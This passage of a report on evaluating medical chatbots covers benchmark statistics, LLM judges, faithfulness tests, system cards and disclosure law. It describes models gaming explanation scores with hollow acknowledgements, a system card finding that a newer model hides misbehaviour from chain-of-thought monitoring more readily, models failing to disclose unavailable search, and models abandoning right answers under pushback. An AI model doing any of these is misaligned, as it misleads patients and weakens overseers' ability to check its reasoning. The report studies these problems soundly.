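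If a rival passes 85 of 100 different questions, five points more than the first system, the interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. Each system would need about 440 questions before the interval for a difference that size just excluded zero. Giving both systems the same 100 questions helps narrow the interval. If the rival passed seven that the first system failed, and failed two that the first system passed, the interval would run from about 1 point worse to 11 points better.

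Statements from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent statements. A common correction divides the total number of statements by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per answer and r is the correlation between them. With ten statements per answer and a correlation of 0.3, 100 statements count as about 27 independent ones. The range for a source-support score of 0.80 is then 0.62 to 0.91.

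Rules that penalize the weakest part are also sensitive to errors in measuring it. If A's faithfulness score came from 100 answers that followed a hint, its 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.29. Across that interval, A's harmonic mean ranges from 0.30 to 0.52, but its average ranges only from 0.61 to 0.66. If B's score of 0.60 also came from 100 such answers, its interval is 0.50 to 0.69, so B is only just above the floor.

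### Questions, versions and model judges

These intervals assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, which can't be checked with a formula. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites evidence that a ranking of models on exam questions can reverse on cases drawn from health records. The score also depends on the proportion of hard questions. Based on its removal scores in the study by Bolla and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.5 would score 0.31 on a test with 80% hard questions and 0.10 on one with 80% easy questions. A hospital would do best to draw its questions at random from its own patients' messages, with their permission, and to fix the selection before it sees any answers.

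A score also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The developer may replace the model, its instructions or its search index without renaming the product. The published score should therefore include a date and a version, and the tester should repeat the test after each change, reusing some questions so that the results are comparable and adding new ones in case the old ones were in the model's training data.

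Because doctors are expensive, another language model often does the marking. Testers usually compare its marks with doctors' marks on a sample, report high agreement and then treat its marks as if doctors had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that this increases the number of false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

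An invented case shows how such a finding could arise. Two systems each give sound explanations 80% of the time, but one writes longer explanations. The judging model is biased toward length and passes a quarter of that system's unsound explanations, so that system scores 85% and the other 80%. The judge still agrees with doctors on 97.5% of explanations overall. With 2,000 questions per system, the false five-point lead would be more than four times its standard error. Most researchers would publish it, and adding questions would make it look more certain without correcting the bias.

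Raw agreement also looks high when most explanations pass. If doctors and the judge each pass 90%, they will agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rubric review cites an audit of 21 judging models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

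Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample marked by people to correct the judge. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + (doctors' rate − judge's rate) on the sample

If the judge passes 84% of 1,000 explanations, and in a sample of 100 it passes 85 while doctors pass 76, the corrected rate is 75%. The method also widens the interval to allow for the size of the sample. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human marks, and his rule of thumb is to discard a judge if the squared correlation between its marks and people's is below 0.2. If one system writes longer answers than another, the sample should include enough answers from both to reveal a bias like the one above.

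### Training towards the score

Once buyers care about a score, developers have a reason to train for it, and every part of the score can rise without any explanation getting better. A model can improve its source support by making fewer statements and leaving out those that are hard to support. It can acknowledge every planted hint by adding to each answer a sentence saying that it considered all opinions in the message. The woman couldn't tell from that sentence whether her sister's opinion had changed the advice, because it would appear either way.

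A model can get a high removal score just as easily by changing its answer whenever a named fact is missing. Such a model would be worse at medicine, because a patient who forgot to mention her flight would get different advice even when the swelling alone was reason enough to see a doctor. Meditron's "unknown" replies show that a model can gain points this way without anyone intending it.

Testers can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and varying the kinds of hint. They can also include hints that hardly ever change the model's answer. If the model claims to have considered those too, its acknowledgements mean little. Testers should report accuracy on the shortened questions beside the removal score, so that readers can see when a model is brittle. These precautions work best if someone other than the developer holds the test.

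### Whether validation would do instead

Some researchers think that scoring explanations distracts from testing whether the advice is right. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with individual patients, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. They accept that explanations can be useful for examining how a system behaves in general. But a doctor with one patient often can't judge whether an explanation is sensible, and has to rely on intuition.

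In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a broader case for putting accuracy ahead of explainability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found him to be the figurehead of one side. London argues that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and that careful testing is frequently more reliable than the theory behind a treatment. Any preference for a less accurate system puts patients at risk. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* recounts that critics have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". If an explainable system is right for 900 patients in 1,000 and an opaque one is right for 930, the explanations must prevent more than 30 errors to justify using the less accurate system. The trials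 so far give little reason to expect that they would.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that people read explanations as statements about causes. They may then trust a model because it confirms what they believed, or reject a good one because its reasons clash with what they know.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this is a false choice, since validation should happen anyway. They think the difficulty with individual patients applies mainly to images, where a highlighted patch doesn't show what the model recognized in it. A fact such as a glucose level or a long flight has a clear meaning that a doctor can assess. They also note that explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

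Validation in one place may not hold in another. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument about a model that read eye scans better than specialists during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. They answer that a doctor can detect such a mismatch from a good account of how the developer built and tested the model, without an explanation of each output. That answer is fair for a tool with one job, but a general chatbot answers such a wide range of questions that no developer could validate it for each. Even so, the objection is right to put accuracy first, and the score should require a minimum level of accuracy that good explanations cannot offset.

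A patient must be able to challenge the advice she gets, and validation doesn't give her the means to do so. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, list thirteen pieces of information she would need. Some concern the system as a whole, such as its training data and its performance. Others concern her own case, such as which of her data the system used, the key facts that led to the diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration. Ploug and Holm argue that an error rate alone gives a patient little to work with. The woman can't tell from a one-in-ten error rate whether the chatbot is wrong in her case, but if she learns that it relied on her pills, she can point out that they contain no oestrogen.

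Her challenge works only if the model's stated reason is faithful. If the sister's guess produced the advice, the woman can correct the point about the pills and the model will still reach the same conclusion, perhaps with a new reason. The right to challenge advice therefore justifies measuring faithfulness, but it doesn't justify explanations that merely sound right. That right also has a limit, because explanations help people find systematic errors, such as treating all contraceptive pills alike, much more than random ones, as *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes.

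The chatbot is a poor judge of whether a challenge to its answer is correct. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" without adding new information. The models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a patient who questions a recommendation should be able to have a person review it. In this case, a pharmacist could tell the woman over the phone which kind of pill she takes, but someone would still have to look at her leg.

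## What transparency reports contain and how to judge one

Patients and buyers can use such scores only if someone publishes them, and the natural place is a transparency report. The two common forms are the model card, a short structured sheet about one model, and the system card, a report on a released system that can be as long as a short book.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the first of these in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), after researchers had found commercial systems that worked worse for some groups of people than for others. Their template covers who made the model, its version, what it is and isn't meant for, and how well it works for separate groups. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have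 hidden this difference.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) drafted an Applied Model Card for AI products in health care. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*, CHAI's chief executive compared the card to a nutrition label and said it was for health systems choosing what to buy. Developers fill in CHAI's *Applied Model Card* through an online form, and anyone can read the finished cards in a public registry. US rules separately require 31 facts about AI products that come with electronic health records, and DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* offers a similar sheet for reporting them.

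No one person knows enough to complete a model card. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among the developer who trained the model, someone who studies how technology affects society, and a project organizer. A card for a health assistant also needs a clinician, because an engineer may not know that some contraceptive pills carry a higher risk of blood clots than others.

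### Empty entries and useful ones

An entry is useful if someone could discover that it is false, and if it would change what some reader does. "AI can make mistakes" meets neither condition. The table contrasts empty and useful entries for Calder, an invented health assistant.

| Field | Empty entry | Entry a reader can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and version | Powered by our latest model | Calder 2.4, released 12 October 2026, with web search on. A smaller model answers when demand is high. |
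| Intended use and users | For information only | Helps adults in the US decide how soon to seek care for a new symptom. Not for children or for changing a dose. |
| Training data | Diverse, high-quality data | Another company's base model, whose sources we do not know, plus 60,000 transcripts from nurse phone lines in three states, all in English. |
| Evaluations | Industry-leading accuracy | Right urgency for 450 of 500 messages (90%, interval 87% to 92%), as judged by two nurses. |
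| Known failures | AI can make mistakes | Treats all contraceptive pills alike. Missed 7 of 40 clots when the message called the pain a cramp. |
| Differences between patient groups | Tested for fairness | Right urgency for 95% of the 417 messages in English and 65% of the 83 in Spanish. |
| Human oversight | Use with professional judgment | No clinician reads an answer before the user does. Users can ask a nurse to call back between 8 am and 8 pm. |
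| Monitoring after release | We monitor continuously | Nurses review 200 random conversations a month. In September, 6 of the answers were not urgent enough. |
| Changes | Bug fixes and improvements | New base model on 12 October. We repeated every test. Accuracy on dose questions fell from 88% to 81%, so Calder now refers those to a pharmacist. |

The useful entries make Calder look worse than the empty ones do. A buyer who only counted the faults in each product's card would favour developers who had tested less.

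### Which model answers, and what it is for

A product's name is a poor guide to which model wrote an answer. In eleven weeks of 2026, OpenAI published four reports on successive models: *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November). A hospital that tested a chatbot in early September may have ended up with a different model by Christmas. Newer models aren't always better at health questions. On one test of health answers, the software company Vellum lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 56.6.

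Sometimes a different model answers even though the product hasn't changed. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one of those apps, a tester had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. This affected medicine because the biology filter also caught routine clinical questions. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Fixes Claude Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these switches by about 85%. A health product's version entry should list every model that might answer and what triggers a switch.

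A transparency report should also give the settings used for each test. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest. This is useful because a clinic whose patients will get quick answers can see that the capability scores are too optimistic for them.

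Statements of intended use are harder to act on. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI executives emphasize that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. One of them also reports that the company's latest models send people who need emergency care to get it more than 99% of the time, and avoid unnecessary referrals 99% of the time. Deciding who needs emergency care is close to diagnosis, and it is what the woman with the sore calf wants from the chatbot. If the company tests a product for a use, the entry on intended use should mention that use.

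The two 99% figures should also come with the question set and the number of cases. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a real emergency. At those rates the chatbot would catch at least 99 of them and send about 1,000 other people to hospital, ten for each person who needed to go. If emergencies were ten times as common, the ratio would be about one to one. Readers can't tell which ratio is closer to the real one without knowing what people ask.

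### Training data

Most entries on training data are of little use to a user. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, at least names three kinds of source for GPT-5.2: public internet pages, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Nine months later, the same section for GPT-6 Astra mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information.

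Google's card for MedGemma, its open medical model, is more informative. It lists the medical datasets used in training, such as MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from one hospital in Boston. A radiologist in Nairobi can tell from this that she should test the model on her own patients' images first. But MedGemma is a component for developers to adapt and validate, so its card doesn't describe any assistant that a patient would use.

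For someone reading test scores, the most important fact about the training data is whether it included the test questions. MedQA's exam questions are public, so they may well be in every current model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

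### Evaluations and HealthBench

In CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template*, developers report results for usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, they state the goal of the metric, the result, what the result means, the type of test, the testing data and how the validation was done. Of these items, other reports most often omit what the result means, and that explanation would help most with the test that chatbot developers now usually report.

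That test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria. Each criterion applies to one conversation and carries points, which are negative for things an answer should not do. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. For each conversation,

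score = points earned / highest possible points

A hypothetical marking scheme for the calf-pain message gives 9 points for telling her to get care today, 5 for explaining why swelling on one side matters, and 4 for asking which pill she takes. It takes away 6 for telling her that she definitely has a clot. An answer that sends her to a doctor today and explains the swelling, but says she definitely has a clot, earns 9 + 5 − 6 = 8 of the 18 possible points, a score of 0.44. HealthBench averages these scores over all the conversations.

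Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now adjusts for length:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters per answer, scores run from 0 to 100, and c is a penalty that differs between versions of the test. For HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' tasks, c is 1.47. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score is 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500, or 64.7. These are the adjusted scores from the Astra card, with the raw scores in brackets:

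| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

On the main HealthBench test, GPT-5.5 has a better raw score than Astra but a worse adjusted one. The adjusted score suits a patient who wants a short answer, while the raw score might suit a doctor who wants everything that could be relevant. OpenAI publishes both scores, along with the lengths and the penalties, so readers can choose which to use. This makes the entry one of the more useful in any current system card.

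But the card has gaps. It gives 95% intervals for some of its tests of resistance to misuse but none for HealthBench, so a reader can't tell whether the model's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the main test could be due to chance. OpenAI thinks that test is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends the Professional version. An average also doesn't show how much the answers vary, which matters because the woman with the sore calf gets only one. TechRound reports that when researchers asked models the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average.

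Comparing developers is harder still, because a buyer who took one number from each developer's report could put either model first. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, above Astra's adjusted 64.7, but Vellum gives Fable 5 an adjusted score of 60.9. Length adjustment probably explains much of the gap between Fable 5's two scores. LLM Reference also warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards.

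### Known failures and groups of patients

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) names some failures that physicians look for in health answers, including missing a warning sign, failing to ask for context and ignoring what care is available locally. GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at the time, made fewer of these mistakes than older models and than physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI. This is good evidence that the answers had improved. To act on it, a patient would need to know when the remaining failures happen. If she knew only that a model misses warning signs, she could be careful, but if she knew that it misses clots when the user describes the pain as a cramp, she would also know what to write.

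This field should also cover incidents after release. Fierce Healthcare describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a clot in the lungs, which is also what the woman's sister is worried about. An OpenAI vice president replied that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. Whoever is right, a useful entry would state whether the developer had tested the current model on similar messages and what the tests found.

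Separate results for different groups of patients are rarer. HealthBench conversations cover 49 languages, but the Astra card gives one average for each version of the test. It does have separate safety tests for users under 18. The bias tests in one of Anthropic's system cards cover politics, elections and a general set of social stereotype questions, so a model could pass them all and still give less urgent advice to people who write in Spanish.

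Calder's average rate is 90%, but its rate for Spanish is only 65%. Because the test included only 83 messages in Spanish, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 54% to 74%, but even its upper end is far below the rate for English. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients could decide for this reason not to offer Calder to them yet. A random sample of messages will often include too few from a small group to support even this conclusion, so a developer that tests on one should collect extra messages from that group and report them separately.

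### Oversight, monitoring and corrections

Developers can describe human involvement in ways that are true but easy to misread. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that a physician reviews another one every few minutes. These reviews shape training and testing, but ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so a patient can't assume that a doctor has seen the answer they received. An entry on oversight should state who, if anyone, sees an answer before the patient acts on it, and what that person can change.

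Monitoring after release covers real conversations. OpenAI runs automated checks for possible factual errors in health answers, and in June 2026 it reported that the share of answers with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. That could be a fall from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. Even at 0.29%, a billion answers would include 2.9 million with a flagged error. The share also depends on what the checks can detect. If a model's mistakes become subtler, flags can fall faster than mistakes.

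The leading laboratories do better on corrections. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted in the Astra card that it had revised the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfigured test. Vellum had recorded the adjusted Professional score at launch as 63.4, so the correction raised it by 1.3 points. The note gives the date and the cause but omits the old figure, which buyers who had relied on it would want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has a more precise correction, published two days after the card. It identifies the affected section and changes the setting at which the model did best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort".

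The figures reported for older models can also change without a correction. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from those it published at launch. A buyer tracking a product over a year should therefore compare models within one card rather than build a trend from several.

### What the health documents report about explanations

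Neither OpenAI's June article on health nor the health section of the Astra card reports a test of whether the model's explanations to users are faithful. HealthBench can't test this because the grading model is given only the conversation and the answer. An answer gets 5 points for explaining the swelling, whether the advice came from the swelling or from the sister's guess. In the comparison with physicians, doctors rated 3,500 answers for accuracy, communication and how much they would help with a decision, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such ratings can't measure faithfulness either.

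The Astra card contains relevant evidence under other headings. In a section on monitoring, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. A hospital that read only the health section would see the Professional score rise from 60.5 to 64.7, but would not learn that the same upgrade had made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

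Another of the card's tests is closer to what a patient needs. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message omits that search was unavailable. As in the planted-hint test, the testers know in advance what the model ought to disclose. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The woman would want to know that the chatbot had been unable to look anything up, and a developer could run this test on health questions with very little extra work.

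Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test that used planted hints, but the test covered the model in general rather than its health answers. A hospital would look for such a test in the health section.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Judging many reports this way takes time, but researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities already do some of it. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others use to build products such as health assistants. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies.

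Each indicator has a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) includes an indicator for whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. The indicators fall into three groups. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Model indicators cover its properties, risks and testing, and downstream indicators cover its release, use and effects on society.

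For the Index's first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public documents themselves and let companies dispute the scores. In 2024 they instead asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Many of these companies disclosed previously unpublished information, covering about 17 indicators on average, so the Index itself increased transparency.

In 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only 7 submitted a report. They scored 13 companies in all and wrote the other 6 reports themselves. Those 6 companies included Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own reports the year before. An AI agent helped find documents, and a person checked everything it found. Wan and colleagues observe that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and discuss them with the researchers. A low score can therefore reflect a company's unwillingness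 to take part as well as a lack of published facts.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean score of 41 out of 100 in the latest edition, from December 2025, down 17 points from 2024 and only 4 points above 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. IBM and Writer, which mostly sell to businesses, improved a lot.

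The fall in the mean exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the Index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The mean of the other nine is about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. The researchers also replaced or tightened many indicators in 2025, partly to ensure that the disclosed information was useful. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points. But some companies did publish less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

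Comparing companies within one edition avoids these problems. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two it missed were a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. The data policy matters to anyone who has pasted medical records into a chatbot. Companies that let anyone download their models scored higher on average, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can inspect the model's parameters but may still not know what data the company trained it on.

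The Index measures disclosure, not safety or the quality of explanations. Two companies that published equally detailed results for the same test would both earn a point on an indicator for publishing such results, even if one model passed 90% of the time and the other 10%. IBM's score of 95 is therefore a reason to expect that a buyer can find out how IBM built its model more easily than how xAI built its own, but it is no reason to trust a health answer from an IBM model.

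The Index also covers one flagship model per company, which was o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Both companies have replaced those models several times since. A health assistant built on such a model also adds its own instructions, search tools and safeguards, which need their own documentation.

### Public documents on radiology software

Approved medical products can also have incomplete public documentation. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues looked for public information on 14 AI products for radiology that carried the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. They asked 55 questions about each product's development, testing, ethics and limits, and gave one point for complete information, half a point for partial information and zero for none. The products scored between 6% and 61% of the possible points, with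 a median of 29%.

The largest gaps were in training data, ethical questions and limits on use, and few makers published warnings about particular groups of patients or kinds of hospital. These scores cover only public documents. A hospital that buys a product may get more information from the maker, and regulators see files that the public does not. But patients whose scans go through the software and hospitals still drawing up a shortlist have only the public documents.

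### An entry for explanation tests

None of the templates above has a field specifically for test results on explanations, although a developer could put them under safety in CHAI's card. The entry can be short, like the following one for Calder.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Calder 2.4 of 12 October 2026, default settings, web search on. A university hospital ran the tests from 19 to 30 October. |
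| Question set | 400 messages in English, drawn at random from adult users who had agreed to it. The hospital fixed the set before seeing any answers and has not published it. |
| Source support | The cited pages supported 84% of 3,240 statements (interval 82% to 86%). Every statement had support in 37% of answers (32% to 42%). |
| Planted hint | The hospital dropped 38 messages because the advice varied when it asked them repeatedly. To the other 362 it added a relative's guess that the problem was minor. The advice became less urgent for 62 of them (17%, interval 14% to 21%). The explanation mentioned the guess in 17 of those 62 cases (27%, interval 18% to 40%). |
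| Removal | For 200 of the messages, deleting all the facts that the explanation named changed the advice 39% of the time (33% to 46%). Deleting the same amount of other text changed it 11% of the time (7% to 16%). |
| Limits | No messages in Spanish and none about children. One kind of hint only. Where the remaining text still implied a deleted fact, the removal test will have missed its effect. Nobody examined the model's internal activity. The results do not apply to the smaller model that answers at busy times, or to later versions. |

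A clinic could act on this entry. The facts Calder cites tend to affect its advice, so a nurse who takes over a conversation can use the explanation as a first guide to which facts the system used. But when a relative's guess has made the advice less urgent, the explanation usually leaves out the guess. The nurse should therefore also read the patient's own message, especially if Calder has told someone to wait and see.

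## What the law requires AI systems that give advice to disclose

No law requires a developer to publish explanation tests like Calder's. Disclosure laws impose three separate duties: to say that AI is used, to document the system, and to explain a particular output. A company could fulfil the first two without explaining to the woman with the sore calf why its chatbot told her to see a doctor. The table shows who owes each duty under the main rules.

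| Rule | Duty | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Texas rules on AI in health care | Say that AI is used | Health care providers | Patients |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Say that AI is used | Developers of systems that interact with people | Users |
| US certification of health record software, until 28 December 2026 | Document the system | Developers of the software | Hospitals and clinicians |
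| California's law on frontier AI | Document the system | Developers of the largest models | The public |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 53 | Document the system | Developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Mainly regulators and businesses that use the systems or build on the models |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain an output's role in a decision | Organizations that use high-risk systems | The person affected |
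| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Explain a refusal | Lenders | Applicants |

### Saying that AI is used

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. Providers can leave it out if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, and messages about appointments or bills don't need it.

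If the woman had sent her question through her clinic's website and a chatbot had answered, she would have received this notice. The law doesn't cover the general chatbot on her phone, because the company behind it isn't a health care provider.

Texas has had a broader rule since January 2026. Providers must tell patients when they use AI in connection with a health service or treatment. They must do this by the day they first provide the service or treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as they reasonably can. Since August 2026, the EU has required developers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

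This duty is most useful when people could mistake an AI system's message for a doctor's, because those who open a chatbot to ask a health question already know that a machine will answer.

A lawyer's duty to disclose AI use depends on the client and the task. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to tell clients they use AI if the clients ask, and to do so unasked if the output will influence a significant decision, such as whether a case is worth pursuing. Under the opinion, lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

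Under the opinion, lawyers should also verify what the tool produces, with more checking for some tools and tasks than for others. A lawyer who reads the cited case should notice if it is real but doesn't support the claim. The opinion doesn't require the tool's developer to disclose anything.

### The 31 source attributes

The most detailed US duty to document health AI is about to end. It applies to companies that want their electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls certification voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programs, so developers have a strong reason to seek it.

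Since January 2025, certified software has had to offer users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool that its developer supplies with it. The attributes fall into nine groups. A predictive tool is one that has learned from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output. This definition is broad enough to include a language model.

| Group | Number | What the attributes cover |
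|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what value it produces, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Situations in which the developer advises against using the tool, and its known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included, whether the tool uses traits such as race or age, how well the data represent different groups, and how relevant they are to the place of use |
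| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Which outside data someone tested the tool on, who tested it, which groups the data represented, and how the test worked |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source, the same two on outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone monitors validity and fairness, and the results for both on local data |
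| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

A complete set of the 31 attributes would document a system better than most of what chatbot developers publish voluntarily. But the developer may state that information isn't available for some attributes, including those on external validation. None of the attributes explains an individual output, so a nurse could read every entry for a sepsis alert and still not know why it went off for a particular patient.

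The requirement has also never applied to a general chatbot that people use at home, because such a chatbot isn't certified record software.

### Why the agency is removing them

ONC proposed to drop the attributes in December 2025 and did so in the HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, gave several reasons:

- Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. The office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an entry.
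- The office had once predicted that the policy would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to better sepsis tools. It had found no research showing that hospitals now evaluated or used AI better.
- The duty binds makers of certified record software but not other companies that sell similar AI, and the office has no authority over those companies.
- Developers called the requirements a burden that held back innovation. A January 2025 executive order had also told agencies to review actions taken under an earlier order on AI safety, which the president had revoked.

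The evidence about readers is limited. When the office made its proposal, the attributes had been available for less than a year. The letter it cites on clinicians' lack of time dates from April 2025, when the requirement was under four months old, and came from the trade association of the companies that had to comply. A hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading its entries would also have had little reason to announce it. The point about unequal treatment is stronger, since a hospital can buy much the same sepsis alert from a company that does not have to provide documentation. However, this supports extending the duty to such companies as much as it supports ending the duty.

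A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee AI, not bedside clinicians.

The California Department of Justice (2026) objected, citing its own inquiry into hospitals. Many hospitals had told it that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased and generally couldn't see how the tools worked. It also cited a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 member responses rated transparency as important. It argued that the office should improve the entries if some clinicians struggle with them.

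These objections are better evidence that people wanted information than that the 31 attributes provided it. The inquiry began in 2022, before the attributes existed, and people who join a coalition on health AI probably care about transparency more than most people do. Even those who rate transparency as important may not read 31 entries.

One of the department's examples is a widely used program meant to find patients who needed extra care. It used patients' past health costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. An honest entry on what value the tool produces would have shown a buyer that it measured costs.

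The office had planned to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed 14 and revised seven. It kept its plan for the source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office acknowledged the value of transparency in the final rule but considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers, was still evaluating the final rule on the day of its release but welcomed several changes.

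Developers no longer have to display the attributes, and they also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The deleted text also appears to include a requirement, dating from 2012, that certified software show a citation or other source for decision support based on published evidence. A clinician could use that citation to check whether the source supports the advice.

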